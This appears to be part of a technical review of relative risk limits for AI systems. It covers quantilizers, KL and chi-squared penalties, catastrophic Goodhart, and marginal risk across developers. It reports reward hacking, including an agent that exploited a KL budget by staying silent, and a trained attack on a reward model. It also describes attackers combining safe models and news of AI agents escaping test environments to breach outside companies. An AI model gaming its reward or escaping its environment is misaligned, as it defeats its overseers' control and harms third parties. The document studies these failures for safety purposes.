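A quantilizer with q = 0.01 makes no action more than 100 times as likely as it is under the reference policy. Whether a catastrophic action becomes that much more likely depends on its score. If the reference policy takes such an action once in 10 million choices, the quantilizer takes one at most once in 100,000.

- If the action always ranks in the top 1%, the quantilizer takes it once in 100,000 choices.
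- If its rank has nothing to do with the harm, the rate stays at about 1 in 10 million.
- If it always ranks below the top 1%, the quantilizer never takes it.

Selection can therefore make a system safer. The worst case is plausible when the score rewards whatever makes the action dangerous, as when an agent earns points for speed and can save time by skipping a safety check. The designer often can't tell which case applies, because the score doesn't measure the harm and the records contain no catastrophes.

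A 1 in 100,000 chance of catastrophe per choice matters more when a system makes many choices. The table gives the chance of at least one catastrophe if the choices are independent.

| Number of choices | Reference | Quantilizer, worst case |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.01% | 1.0% |
| 10,000 | 0.1% | 9.5% |
| 100,000 | 1.0% | 63% |

To keep the total chance below 1% over 10,000 choices, the designer would have to raise q to about 0.1 and accept a lower score.

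### Plans chosen one step at a time

In that example, any single choice could cause the catastrophe. The bound weakens much faster when a catastrophe requires several connected steps and the agent quantilizes each one. If every step can become 1/q times as likely, a sequence of T steps can become (1/q)^T times as likely.

Suppose a catastrophe takes three steps, and the reference takes each one about 1 time in 215 when it has the opportunity. It therefore completes the sequence about once in 10 million times. A 0.01-quantilizer could take each step 46% of the time and complete the sequence 10% of the time, a million times as often as the reference. Each step stays within its own ratio bound, and a monitor that checked steps one by one would detect only actions that the reference also takes occasionally.

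If the agent ranks whole plans and picks from the top 1%, it completes the sequence at most once in 100,000 times. A designer who can't rank whole plans can get the same bound by having the agent pick from a larger top fraction, q = 0.01^(1/T), at each of the plan's T steps. This fraction is 0.22 for three steps, 0.63 for ten and 0.95 for a hundred, so in a hundred-step plan the agent would discard only about the worst 5% of options at each step.

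The milder setting lowers performance. Suppose a plan's score is the sum of ten independent step scores that follow the same bell curve. Picking from the top 1% of whole plans raises the expected score by 2.67 standard deviations. Quantilizing each step at 0.63 gives the same overall ratio bound but raises the expected score by only 1.89 standard deviations.

### What a KL budget allows

A limit on KL divergence can let a single rare event become far more likely than a ratio bound would. If the reference causes a catastrophe with probability p and the new policy does so with probability p′, the divergence is at least

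p′ × log( p′ / p ) + (1 − p′) × log( (1 − p′) / (1 − p) )

The new policy achieves this minimum if it keeps all other outcomes in the same proportions as before. For a catastrophe with p = 1 in 10 million, the minimum values are as follows.

| New probability of catastrophe | Times likelier than before | Least divergence, in nats |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 100 | 0.00004 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10,000 | 0.008 |
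| 1 in 100 | 100,000 | 0.11 |
| 1 in 20 | 500,000 | 0.61 |
| 26% | 2.6 million | 3.6 |
| Certain | 10 million | 16.1 |

Best-of-100 sampling has a divergence of about 3.6 nats and can raise the probability of this catastrophe to at most 1 in 100,000. Another policy with the same divergence could cause it 26% of the time, so a developer can't tell from the divergence alone which kind of policy they have.

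These figures show what a budget permits, which may be far from what training produces. Under a KL penalty of weight β, the best policy raises the probability of a catastrophic answer from 1 in 10 million to 26% only if that answer's reward exceeds that of ordinary answers by about 15β, or 1.5 points when β = 0.1. A dangerous or worthless answer can receive such a high reward only if the reward model can make large enough errors.

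### Heavy-tailed errors and "catastrophic Goodhart"

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) treats the reward as the sum of an answer's true utility and an error. It proves that if rewards under the reference are heavy-tailed, there are policies with an arbitrarily high average reward and a KL divergence from the reference arbitrarily close to zero.

The construction takes all answers with rewards above some threshold t and raises their total probability to c/t, for a fixed number c. This adds at least about c to the average reward, because rewards greater than t now occur with probability c/t. As t grows, the policy gives these answers less often, so its divergence from the reference shrinks, but their rewards grow enough to keep the gain from shrinking too.

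The table gives the divergence needed to add about 20 points to the average reward in this way for two reference distributions. One has a heavy tail, where the probability of a reward above t is 1/t², and the other has an exponential tail, where it is e^(−t).

| Rewards made more likely | Heavy tail | Exponential tail |
|---|---|---|
| Above 100 | 0.60 nats | 19.5 nats |
| Above 1,000 | 0.08 nats | 19.9 nats |
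| Above 1 million | 0.00015 nats | 20.0 nats |

With the exponential tail, even the cheapest way of adding 20 points costs about 17 nats.

If the errors are heavy-tailed and true utility is light-tailed, a policy with almost no divergence from the reference can earn an enormous reward without being any more useful. Kwa and colleagues call this "catastrophic Goodhart", after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good one when people make it a target. "Catastrophic" here means that optimization achieves nothing of value, which doesn't necessarily imply a disaster.

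But the theorem holds for any heavy-tailed quantity with a finite average. If harm under the reference is such a quantity, a policy with almost no divergence from the reference can have an arbitrarily large expected harm. Under a ratio bound, expected harm could be at most 1/q times its value under the reference.

Kwa and colleagues also show that if utility and error are both light-tailed and independent, and utility has no upper limit, weakening the KL penalty leads to policies with arbitrarily high true utility. The independence assumption is important. For example, if a reward model makes errors only on mediocre answers, and those errors vary more than true quality does, the very highest scores will go almost entirely to mediocre answers, even though the errors are light-tailed and average zero.

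They proved similar results for an agent that picks at random among answers scoring above a threshold, which is how a quantilizer behaves as q shrinks. If the errors are independent and their tail is sufficiently heavier than that of utility, the average utility of the selected answers falls back to the reference's average as the threshold rises, because an extreme score is then most likely to come from an extreme error. So a quantilizer with a very small q may take on more risk for no real benefit, although its ratio bound still holds.

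The theorem shows that such policies exist, but not that training will find them. Kwa and colleagues note that training could instead lead to policies with high reward and high divergence, some of which might be useful. They think catastrophic Goodhart is more likely when a developer caps the divergence or adjusts the penalty to keep the divergence near a target. Once the average reward is very high, a policy can gain more reward by making its exploits more extreme than by answering well.

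### Tests of real reward models

Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models, one based on Pythia 1.4B and the other Starling 7B-alpha, to see whether real rewards are heavy-tailed. They used each model to score 30,000 random sequences of tokens (the words and word fragments that language models process). They also used Starling to score 16,000 sequences written by the language model Llama 7B-chat. The rewards looked light-tailed, except that Starling's results on random text were ambiguous.

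Random sampling seldom reaches the extreme tail, so they also searched for sequences with unusually high rewards. The best one was so unlikely under Llama that a policy producing it 1% of the time would diverge from Llama by about 13 nats. This would raise the average reward by less than 0.03 points, so it would be a very inefficient way to exploit the reward.

The search covered only a tiny part of the possible sequences, and 16,000 samples are too few to estimate the probability of an answer that appears once in 10 million times. Light-tailed rewards also don't rule out harmful dependence between error and utility. Kwa and colleagues suspect such dependence because optimizing against small reward models is known to reduce true quality eventually, and their theorem for independent, light-tailed errors would not predict this.

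Developers can prevent heavy-tailed rewards by capping them. But Kwa and colleagues give the example of an agent that trades shares, whose real profits and losses are heavy-tailed. If its reward stops falling once losses reach a certain size, the agent has no reason to prefer a loss of that size to one a thousand times larger.

### Stronger penalties for large ratios

Several researchers propose replacing KL divergence with chi-squared divergence:

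χ²(π ‖ D) = Σ π(x) × ( π(x) / D(x) ) − 1

The chi-squared divergence averages the probability ratios themselves instead of their logarithms. When an action becomes a million times more likely, its ratio counts as a million in the chi-squared average but only about 14 in the KL average.

Suppose a designer sets each kind of limit so that best-of-100 sampling just meets it. The limits then allow very different risks for a catastrophe that has a probability of 1 in 10 million under the reference and causes 1 million units of harm.

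| Limit | Highest probability of catastrophe | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|
| Reference itself | 1 in 10 million | 0.1 |
| Ratio of at most 100 | 1 in 100,000 | 10 |
| Chi-squared divergence of at most 49 | About 1 in 450 | 2,200 |
| KL divergence of at most 3.6 nats | 26% | 260,000 |

Chi-squared divergence is much safer than KL divergence here, but it still allows this catastrophe to become about 22,000 times likelier.

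Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, used it to derive a guarantee about true reward. They assume that the score and the true reward have a correlation r, greater than zero, across the situations and actions that the reference policy produces. Measuring each gain in standard deviations under the reference, they proved that

true gain ≥ (1/r) × [ gain in score − √( (1 − r²) × χ² ) ]

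Suppose the score and the true reward have a correlation r of 0.8 under the reference policy, and the new policy's average score is 2 standard deviations higher. With a chi-squared divergence of 9, the true reward rises by at least 0.25 standard deviations. With a divergence of 16, the lower limit is −0.5, so the new policy may be worse than the reference. The guarantee covers only the average true reward, so catastrophes could still become more likely if better ordinary results outweighed them in the average.

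The divergence in this formula covers both the situations a system reaches and the actions it takes in them. In a simulation of diabetes care, a policy that usually gave slightly less insulin than the reference stayed close to it when compared one action at a time. Over time, though, the small differences added up, and the patient's glucose moved far outside the healthy range.

Laidlaw and colleagues tested the penalties in five settings. The table shows the median true reward in three of them, with each method at its best penalty strength. Higher is better, and the traffic and glucose figures are in thousands.

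| Policy | Traffic control | Glucose monitoring | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | −2.28 | −72.6 | 16.37 |
| No penalty | −57.38 | −599.0 | 9.16 |
| KL, actions only | −1.33 | −73.4 | 16.81 |
| Chi-squared, actions only | −1.29 | −74.8 | 16.94 |
| KL, situations and actions | −1.25 | −48.9 | Same as actions only |
| Chi-squared, situations and actions | −1.15 | −47.6 | Same as actions only |

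For glucose, including the situations mattered much more than the type of divergence. In a fourth setting, pandemic control, the best KL penalty slightly outperformed the best chi-squared one. The case for chi-squared divergence therefore depends more on the mathematics than on these tests, which measured average reward, not rare disasters.

Huang, Zhan and Xie (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, reached a similar view of KL penalties for language models trained on a fixed set of human preferences. They proposed adding chi-squared divergence to a common training method through a one-line change, and proved that this reduces the damage from optimizing an inaccurate reward.

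Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, tested a family of penalties called Rényi divergences. The family includes KL divergence at order 1 and a logarithmic form of chi-squared divergence at order 2. Higher orders penalize large ratios more.

They trained a small language model on a heavy-tailed reward, made by raising each score to a power of up to 10 while keeping its sign. With a power of 8, a score of 2 becomes 256 and a score of 3 becomes 6,561. The ranking of answers doesn't change, but the top scores dominate the average. They used a stronger reward model, which played no part in training, as a proxy for true quality.

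Under the KL penalty, the training reward generally kept rising while the stronger model's scores rose and then collapsed. With orders 2 to 10, those scores generally rose and levelled off. The experiment shows what can happen under a KL penalty if rewards are heavy-tailed, but Zhang and colleagues do not claim that the original reward model's rewards were heavy-tailed.

In a second experiment, the heavy tail came from the reward model itself. Zhang and colleagues trained a language model to attack another reward model with sequences of tokens that did not have to make sense as text. Under the KL penalty, extreme rewards were again more common, and an independent reward model's scores eventually fell. With orders 2 and 4, those scores levelled off. The attacked reward model received only the answer's token numbers, not the user's question, so the attack was easier than it would be in ordinary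 use.

Both experiments gave every penalty the same weight. For any policy, a higher-order divergence is at least as large as a lower-order one, so some of the benefit may have come simply from keeping the model closer to the reference.

### When the reference is an imitation

The reference is often a model trained to imitate a trusted policy. In *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* (2024), Cohen, Bengio and colleagues show why a system that stays close to the imitation may not stay close to the trusted policy.

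Suppose people never take a certain action, but the imitator gives it a probability of 1%. The imitator can still be a good model, since the divergence of the people's behaviour from its predictions is only 0.01 nats. A new system that behaves exactly like the imitator has zero divergence from it, but infinite divergence from the people, because it sometimes takes the action they never take.

A careful imitator has good reason to leave some probability on such actions, because it can't be certain what people would do in a situation where it has never seen them. Cohen and colleagues study an ideal imitator that considers every possible computer program as an explanation of human behaviour and gives shorter programs more weight.

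For each program that predicts the data well, there is another that makes the same predictions until some new event occurs and then maximizes the reward. Both fit the past data equally well, because the event has not happened yet. The second program starts with less weight only because it is longer. If the extra instructions take 20 bits, it has at least about one-millionth of the first program's weight.

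An optimizing agent can wait for the event and then follow the second program. In this example, the switch uses at most 14 nats in total, however long the agent keeps maximizing the reward. More training data reduces the problem very slowly, because simple events that have never happened before keep occurring. Nobody can run this ideal imitator, so the proof is a warning about careful imitation in general, not a measurement of present models.

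For a practical test, Cohen and colleagues used Mixtral, an open language model, as the reference for an agent playing a teacher. Mixtral also played the student, and the agent earned more reward when the student's replies sounded more positive. The agent had a KL budget of 10 or 20 nats for each 256-token conversation.

The agent learned to say nothing, because an empty answer from the student counted as neutral and earned half the maximum reward. Once the agent and the student were both silent, Mixtral predicted that they would stay silent, so the agent used much of its budget to start this pattern and little to maintain it. With a budget of 20 nats, it also switched from double to single spacing to fit more rewards into the conversation.

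A budget of 10 nats corresponds to a factor of about 22,000 in probability. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even 1 in 22,000 of the conversations in the training data had a teacher who kept answering with silence. If they are right, the agent was further from real human behaviour than its budget implied. When GPT-3.5-turbo compared transcripts, it chose the original model over the 10-nat agent 85% of the time and over the 20-nat agent 89% of the time.

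In longer conversations, the share of empty answers stayed about the same with a total budget of 10 nats and rose with 20, although the budget per token was smaller. Cohen and colleagues therefore advise developers to watch the total divergence over a conversation, not the average per token. The experiment supports the idea that an agent can push an imitator into simple, unusual behaviour with little divergence, but it didn't test the claim that the best ways of maximizing reward tend to be simple.

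### The pessimistic imitator

Cohen and colleagues propose using as the reference a different imitator from earlier work by Cohen and others. This imitator keeps a set of models that remain plausible given the data, and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns to it.

| Action | Model 1 | Model 2 | Pessimistic imitator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual action | 70% | 60% | 60% |
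| Less common action | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| Unfamiliar action | 0% | 10% | 0% |
| Ask a person for help | – | – | 10% |

The probabilities of the ordinary actions may add up to less than 100%, and the imitator asks for help the rest of the time. If the true model of the trusted people is in the set, the imitator never gives an action a higher probability than those people do. A KL limit relative to the imitator is then at least as strict as one relative to the people, and any action the people would never take remains impossible. The true model stays in the set with high probability if the designer makes the set large enough.

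A larger set brings more disagreement and therefore more requests for help. Cohen and colleagues report that the sum of the cubes of the help probabilities over unlimited time is finite, so requests must eventually become rare, but possibly slowly. For instance, the help probability could be t^(−0.4) at step t. After a million steps, the system would have asked for help about 6,600 times and would still be asking 0.4% of the time.

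There is also no practical way yet to build this imitator. Cohen and colleagues suggest that a group of separately trained models might approximate it, but they hesitate to recommend this where a catastrophe is possible, since the same explanation could be missing from all of them.

Even a perfect pessimistic imitator would not fix the weakness of KL limits. The imitator protects against actions that people never take, but if people cause a catastrophe once in 10 million times, a KL limit of 3.6 nats still allows one 26% of the time. A ratio bound relative to the imitator would be stricter, because each action's probability would be at most 1/q times its probability for people.

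### Choosing among noisy candidates

Developers also select among whole systems. Suppose a company trains 20 equally risky versions of a model and estimates the risk of each. If the errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10% of the true risk, the lowest estimate will be about 19% too low on average. With 100 versions, it will be about 25% too low.

Selecting among versions can defeat a relative limit. Suppose a company has 20 versions, each 10% riskier than the reference, and may release any version whose estimated risk is no higher than the reference's. Each version has an 18% chance of passing by luck, but the chance that at least one passes is 98%.

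If the versions really differ, part of the winner's apparent advantage is real. When the true differences are as large as the measurement errors, the version that looks safest will appear about 26% safer than average but will actually be about 13% safer. Choosing that version is still sensible, but the company should not treat the estimate it used to choose it as an estimate of its risk.

The size of the bias depends on how much the choice relies on the errors. For bell-curve errors, a known result that Zhang and colleagues cite limits the average bias to

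σ × √(2 × I)

where σ is the size of a typical error and I is the information, in nats, that the choice reveals about the estimates. Choosing among 20 versions reveals at most log 20, or 3.0 nats, so the bias is at most about 24% in the example. A company that chooses mainly by price reveals less and has a smaller bias. Zhang and colleagues show that this protection can fail with heavy-tailed errors. In their example, the information stays limited while the bias grows without limit as the number of candidates rises.

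The company can remove the bias by retesting the chosen version on new cases. But if it keeps retesting other versions until one passes, it is selecting on luck again.

Retesting also doesn't help with harms that the test can't detect. Suppose the company picks the version with the fewest ordinary failures, but versions with fewer ordinary failures tend to have more catastrophes, with a correlation of −0.5 between the two rates. If catastrophe rates typically vary by a factor of 3, the best of 20 versions would typically have a catastrophe rate about 2.8 times that of a middling version. An accurate second test would confirm only that it has few ordinary failures.

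### Limits that ignore the size of the worst losses

Investors face a similar problem with value-at-risk limits, which restrict how often losses may exceed a given amount. In *Value-at-Risk-Based Risk Management*, Basak and Shapiro (2001) worked out how an investor seeking the best overall result would behave under such a limit. They found that these investors often hold more risky assets than investors without the limit, and lose more when losses occur.

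The limit covers the probability of a large loss but not its size. Suppose losses above 10 may occur in at most 1% of cases. One strategy loses 12 in the worst 1%, and another loses 1,000 in those cases but earns slightly more in the rest. Both comply, so an investor who cares mostly about ordinary returns may choose the second. In the model, investors accept larger losses in the cases the limit leaves unprotected in exchange for smaller losses in the others.

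A rule that at most 1% of an AI system's tasks may fail has the same gap if it counts every failure equally. The system could meet the limit by replacing many small failures with a few disastrous ones. Basak and Shapiro recommend a limit based on expected loss instead. Conditional value at risk, which averages the worst cases, would also distinguish the two strategies, because their average losses in the worst 1% are 12 and 1,000.

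The result about investors depends on how the model represents markets. Zhang, Zhou and Zhou (2013) found that the problem is less severe when prices can jump suddenly, because the possibility of a jump leads the investor to protect against large losses.

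## Whether small permitted increases add up

A relative limit usually applies to one decision at a time. If each new model is allowed to be slightly riskier than the last, the increases can compound over a series of releases. Small risks added by many developers can also amount to a large one. Developers who compare themselves with rivals argue that a model that only duplicates what is already on the market leaves total risk about the same. Whether they are right depends largely on the kind of harm.

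### How a margin compounds

If each release may be 10% riskier than the one before, the risk after n releases can be 1.1^n times the original, or about 3.1 times after twelve releases. A difference limit with a margin fixed at 10% of the original risk allows slower growth. A limit always measured against the original model allows a total increase of at most 10%.

| Releases | 10% above the last model | Last model plus 10% of the original risk | 10% above the original model |
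|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| 6 | 1.8 | 1.6 | 1.1 |
| 12 | 3.1 | 2.2 | 1.1 |
| 24 | 9.8 | 3.4 | 1.1 |

These figures are the most that each limit allows, and real releases may be safer than the models they follow. But if the reference is the riskiest model on the market, a safer release doesn't lower the reference. Suppose each new model is equally likely to fall anywhere between 10% safer and 10% riskier than the riskiest one available. Half of the releases will raise the reference, by 5% on average, so after twelve releases it will be about 34% higher. The reference falls only when someone withdraws the riskiest model, which isn't possible if that model's weights are public.

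In *marginal risk is bs*, Krueger points out that a developer can get around such a limit by taking smaller steps at the same overall pace. Under a 10% limit, a developer could still raise the risk by 50% through five releases that each add about 8.5%. Increases from different developers also add up. In Krueger's example, ten companies each raise the risk by 1% a month, for a monthly total of about 10%. If they continued for a year, the risk would more than triple.

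Anthropic's reports describe a small rise of this kind. In April 2026, Anthropic judged the overall risk from its Mythos Preview model to be "very low, but higher than for previous models". *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (Axios, 2026) reports that by August Anthropic had raised its rating for misalignment in high-stakes situations to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents. The labels don't show how large either increase was, and the August change may partly reflect new evidence about existing models rather than a more dangerous new one.

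### When total risk stays the same

By October 2025, thirteen organisations had published safety frameworks. Williams and colleagues found that at least six of these frameworks referred in some way to risk relative to competitors. A developer that wants to lower its safeguards because a rival's are weaker has to get three judgements right.

1. Has the rival's model crossed the capability threshold? This is hard to tell even for a developer's own model. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter protections while it was still working out whether the model required them. For a rival's model, a developer may have to rely on public claims that are incomplete or exaggerated.
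2. Are the rival's safeguards really weaker? Companies keep some safeguards secret, and different techniques can protect equally well.
3. Would lowering its own safeguards leave total risk about the same? The developer has to decide how large an increase would matter, and which safeguards it could relax without exceeding that.

The frameworks don't explain how companies would make these judgements. Williams and colleagues add that companies may overrate their own safeguards and underrate their rivals', and that competition could make this worse.

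Developers' errors about each other's safeguards can compound. Suppose two developers have equally strong safeguards, but each believes the other's are 10% weaker than they are. If they take turns lowering their own to match their estimate of the other's, the weaker set will fall to 53% of its original strength after six moves. If a rule in the spirit of OpenAI's competitor clause required each to stay 5% above its estimate, the weaker set would still fall to 71%. Preventing the decline would require a lead of about 11%, enough to cancel the error.

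Even with perfect information, Williams and colleagues argue, misuse risk stays the same only under certain conditions.

| Condition | What it means | Their assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Awareness | Attackers know about the rival's risky model | Questionable |
| Low switching costs | They can easily move to it | Questionable |
| No complementary models | Using two risky models together gives no extra help | Unlikely |

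The first two conditions matter because attackers may use a well-known model rather than the most dangerous one. Suppose there are 1,000 attempted attacks a year, and attempts succeed 3% of the time with an obscure model that has no safeguards and 2% of the time with a well-known model that has safeguards. If 400 attempts use the obscure model and the rest use the well-known one, 24 succeed. If the two models are equally capable and the well-known model's developer removes its safeguards, its success rate rises to 3% and 30 attempts succeed. That is six more successful attacks a year, even though attackers could already get the same help from the obscure model.

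The number of accidents depends on how much a model is used, so holding a developer to a rival's poor record does little to limit the harm it can add. Williams and colleagues give bad health advice and harm to users' mental health as examples of such accidents. Say a small rival has 10 million conversations a year and causes serious harm in one out of 100,000, or 100 cases. A larger developer has 100 million conversations and, thanks to better safeguards, causes serious harm in one out of 500,000, or 200 cases. If the larger developer lowers its safeguards to the rival's level, its model is still as safe per conversation as the rival's, but its own cases rise to 1,000 and the total for both goes from 300 to 1,100.

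The claim that total risk stays the same is weakest for loss of control, because each system is a separate chance for something to go wrong. As with Krueger's careless virus laboratories, a second risky system can add almost as much risk as the first. Williams and colleagues also note that several escaped models might make one another more dangerous, for instance by exchanging code. The total risk would then be higher than an estimate based on each model's risk alone.

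### Models that are harmful only in combination

*Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* (Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt, 2024) directly tests the condition that attackers gain nothing from using two models together. It studies attackers who divide a harmful task between a capable model that refuses harmful requests and a weaker one that often doesn't. The capable model does the difficult work that looks harmless and the weaker one does the easy part that is harmful, so the attack can work without either model's safeguards failing.

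In one experiment, models had to write working code with a deliberate security flaw. Claude 3 Opus and Llama 2 70B succeeded 43% of the time together, but neither succeeded more than about 3% of the time alone. Splitting the task into parts for a single model hardly helped, so the gain came from combining the models. The gain was smaller for weak models that already succeeded about a quarter of the time alone, and one pairing showed none. The models are now old, the programming questions were artificial, and another language model judged the results, but small judging errors could not explain a jump from 3% to 43%.

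Comparing the two models would have missed this. Claude 3 Opus never succeeded alone, so it looked no riskier than Llama 2 70B and would have met a limit set relative to Llama. Yet releasing Claude to attackers who already had Llama would have raised their success rate by about 40 percentage points. If Claude had come first, Llama's release would have caused that increase. Marginal risk therefore depends on the order of release, and a developer can't settle it permanently with a test before launch.

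Jones and colleagues recommend that developers keep testing combinations after release, since any new model could create a new risk. Ten models on the market make 45 pairs to test, and an eleventh adds ten more.

### Sudden and gradual decline

Williams and colleagues describe how comparison with rivals could erode safety standards through a "race to the bottom", in which the least responsible developer in effect sets the standard for everyone. When one company abandons a safeguard, others quickly follow to avoid a competitive disadvantage. Williams and colleagues find it hard to imagine an airline persuading a regulator to relax its safety measures because a competitor had killed more passengers.

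In the "boiling frog" scenario, named after a frog that doesn't notice its water slowly heating up, risk rises gradually as several companies each lower their safeguards slightly. Each company can reasonably say that its own contribution is small. Williams and colleagues think this scenario is especially plausible when no regulator or other body monitors total risk.

Gradual decline gives outsiders less to react to than a race to the bottom, which begins with a visible act they have a chance to object to. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026) makes a similar point about harm that builds up over many uses and decisions. Such harm may have no single event that makes the whole process apparent, whereas people can picture a nuclear war or an engineered pandemic even if they can't say how likely it is.

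Neither kind of decline is inevitable. Williams and colleagues note that a company known for safety may find it easier to attract customers and staff, be better prepared for future regulation, and lose less of its reputation after an accident. These advantages probably matter most when customers can see the difference in safety, which is difficult when the risk is of rare catastrophes.

### When each developer's share looks small

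Krueger originally argued that, with three to ten leading developers, each one's marginal risk should be only three to ten times smaller than the total. A critic replied in the comments with a counterexample in which each developer has an independent 80% chance of building a system powerful enough to kill everyone, and a 90% chance of failing to align it, or make it reliably act as intended. All are equally likely to build one first, and the first such system decides the outcome, because an aligned one would prevent dangerous rivals from arising.

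With n developers, the chance of disaster is

0.9 × (1 − 0.2^n)

| Developers | Chance that anyone builds the system | Chance of disaster | Added by the last developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 72% | 72 points |
| 2 | 96% | 86.4% | 14.4 points |
| 3 | 99.2% | 89.3% | 2.9 points |

The third developer adds very little because the other two will probably cause the disaster anyway. The risks overlap, so a developer's marginal risk can be small because the total is so high. If any one of the three dropped out, the risk would fall by 2.9 percentage points. Those three reductions add up to 8.6 points, less than a tenth of the total. Small risks hardly overlap, so if three developers each have an independent 1% chance of causing the disaster, the total risk is 2.97% and their marginal risks add up to 99% of that total.

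Krueger accepted the correction and changed his post. He also pointed out that developers' risks are correlated because they use similar technology, so one more developer adds even less risk. But another competitor might push everyone to take more risks. If the third developer's arrival raised the chance of misalignment from 90% to 95% for all three, the chance of disaster would be 94.2%, and the third developer would have added 7.8 percentage points instead of 2.9.

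The example also leaves out coordination, as the critic acknowledged. If one developer stops alone, the risk falls by 2.9 points, but if all three stop, it falls by 89.3. Krueger suggested that when the risk is this high, even a lone developer has good reason not to proceed. He compared the situation to a "stag hunt", in which everyone prefers to cooperate as long as the others do. In a prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, each does better by not cooperating, whatever the others do.

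The third developer could also be more careful than the others. If it had a 50% chance of aligning its system, the chance of disaster would fall from 86.4% with two developers to 76.1% with three. Companies that join the race to make it safer are counting on being more careful than the others, and on not making them hurry.

A threshold based on uniqueness can fail when more than one model could enable the same harm. Meta's February 2025 framework treated a model as critical only if the threatened harm would not occur without "this particular model". Williams and colleagues say it is unclear how Meta applies this test. Under a literal reading, if two models could each enable the same attack, neither would count as critical, because the attack could still occur using the other.

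Courts have faced a similar problem. Williams and colleagues imagine a worker who has worked at five asbestos mines, where exposure at any two is enough to cause cancer. Each company could correctly argue that the worker would have become ill without its mine, but some legal systems would still hold every company liable. A developer that lowers its safeguards because a rival has done so may therefore face more legal risk than its marginal contribution suggests, particularly if it had already recognised the danger.

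### Failures with a shared cause

Part of a system's risk may come from causes it shares with the reference, such as similar training data or the same testing contractor. Call the shared part c and the part specific to each system u. The difference in risk is then

(c + u(new)) − (c + u(ref)) = u(new) − u(ref)

Comparing a new system with a reference doesn't reveal the failures they share, however frequent those are. If a shared flaw makes both systems fail 1% of the time and each system's own flaws add 0.1%, the comparison shows no difference, although the shared flaw causes ten out of every eleven failures. The shared flaw also makes a limit on the ratio of the two failure rates more lenient. If the new system's own failures double to 0.2%, its total rises from 1.1% to 1.2%, which is within a 10% margin.

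When the right answers are unknown, one measure Chen and colleagues use is agreement with human reviewers, which has the same weakness. If an AI system has picked up a bias from the people it replaces, it will agree with them more because of that bias. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* warns that an institution may reinforce such a bias across many cases by repeatedly relying on similar AI recommendations.

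Comparing a model with its predecessors can also miss an inherited flaw. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) cites experience with the company's earlier models as one reason why severe, hidden and pervasive misalignment is unlikely in its current ones. That experience would be misleading if the earlier models had such a flaw and it stayed hidden. Anthropic also relies on other evidence, including an assessment of the current models, and lists as a limitation that capabilities and tendencies might change suddenly as models grow.

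In the summer of 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its models had entered outside companies' systems during cybersecurity tests, and Meta reported a similar incident the following week. The contractor Irregular had run the tests for both, and it called Meta's case the "exact same evaluation-environment issue" that Anthropic had disclosed (Pardesi and Dey, 2026, *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing*). A configuration error had left the models connected to the internet. Pardesi and Dey report that OpenAI's breach of the AI company Hugging Face had a different cause, because an agent got out of its test environment without such an error.

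Martin (2026), in *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more*, also names OpenAI among the companies whose models compromised real systems in Irregular's tests. Irregular declined to say whether other clients had been affected. Gallagher, Manson and Robertson, in *Anthropic, OpenAI cyber failures raise concerns over US national security*, report that Anthropic's breaches went back to April, but that the company found them only in late July, when it audited its tests after OpenAI's disclosure.

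These news reports do not discuss relative risk limits, so the following is an inference from them. Anthropic had no record of such a breach before the audit, so comparing it with another developer that hadn't looked either would have shown no difference. Comparing how the models behaved in the same faulty environment might have shown which was more likely to enter an outside system, but it would not have shown that the environment exposed both to the same danger.

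A shared cause can also turn several small incidents into one large one. Say three developers each have a 1% chance per year of a containment failure. If the failures are independent, there is about a 3% chance of at least one in a given year and a one-in-a-million chance of all three. If every failure comes from the same contractor's mistake, the chance of any failure drops to 1%, but all three happen together. The expected number of failures is the same in both cases. For someone worried about tail events, the second case may be much worse, because simultaneous failures are harder to contain.

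### Keeping track of the total

One remedy is a shared risk budget, which sets a limit for the whole industry and divides it among developers. If the total is 1 in 10,000 a year, ten developers could each have a share of 1 in 100,000, and an eleventh could enter only if the others accepted smaller shares. *CENTRY* (2026) proposes a budget for a single AI system, with limits on the risk contributed by its data, hardware and models. A budget across companies would be harder to agree on, and someone would still have to estimate absolute risk.

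When risks overlap, a shared budget also can't count only each developer's marginal risk, because in the critic's example that would cover just 8.6 of the 89.3 points. The Shapley value, a method from game theory, solves this by averaging what each developer adds over every possible order of entry. In the example, a developer adds 72 points if it enters first, 14.4 if second and 2.9 if third, so each is assigned the average, 29.8 points, and the three shares add up to the total. The method also works for combined misuse. In the code-writing experiment, it would assign about 23 points of the 43% success rate to Llama and 20 to Claude.

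Krueger also mentions a limit on how fast risk may rise, though he had not seen anyone propose one. A limit of 10% a year for the whole industry would close the loophole of taking smaller steps. But if ten companies each released a model every month, each release could add only about 0.08%, which no test could detect. Instead of testing each release, a regulator would have to measure the total once or twice a year.

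Comparing each release with a fixed original reference makes that measurement easier. By the formula used earlier for comparing two failure rates, reliably detecting a 10% increase requires a test large enough that the reference would be expected to cause about 1,650 catastrophes. Detecting the 3.1-fold increase after twelve releases requires only about eight. An evaluator who compares each release only with the one before it could therefore miss every step of an increase that is much easier to detect against the original. Eight catastrophes are still far too many to wait for, but the same advantage applies to near misses and other frequent warning signs.

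A fixed reference doesn't limit how many systems there are or how much people use them. Ziosi and colleagues cite an aviation standard under which failures that would prevent a safe flight and landing should happen no more than once in a billion flight-hours. At 50 million flight-hours a year, that allows one such failure every 20 years on average. If flight-hours double, it allows one every ten years, although each flight is as safe as before. As use grows, a regulator has to either tighten the standard or accept more total harm.

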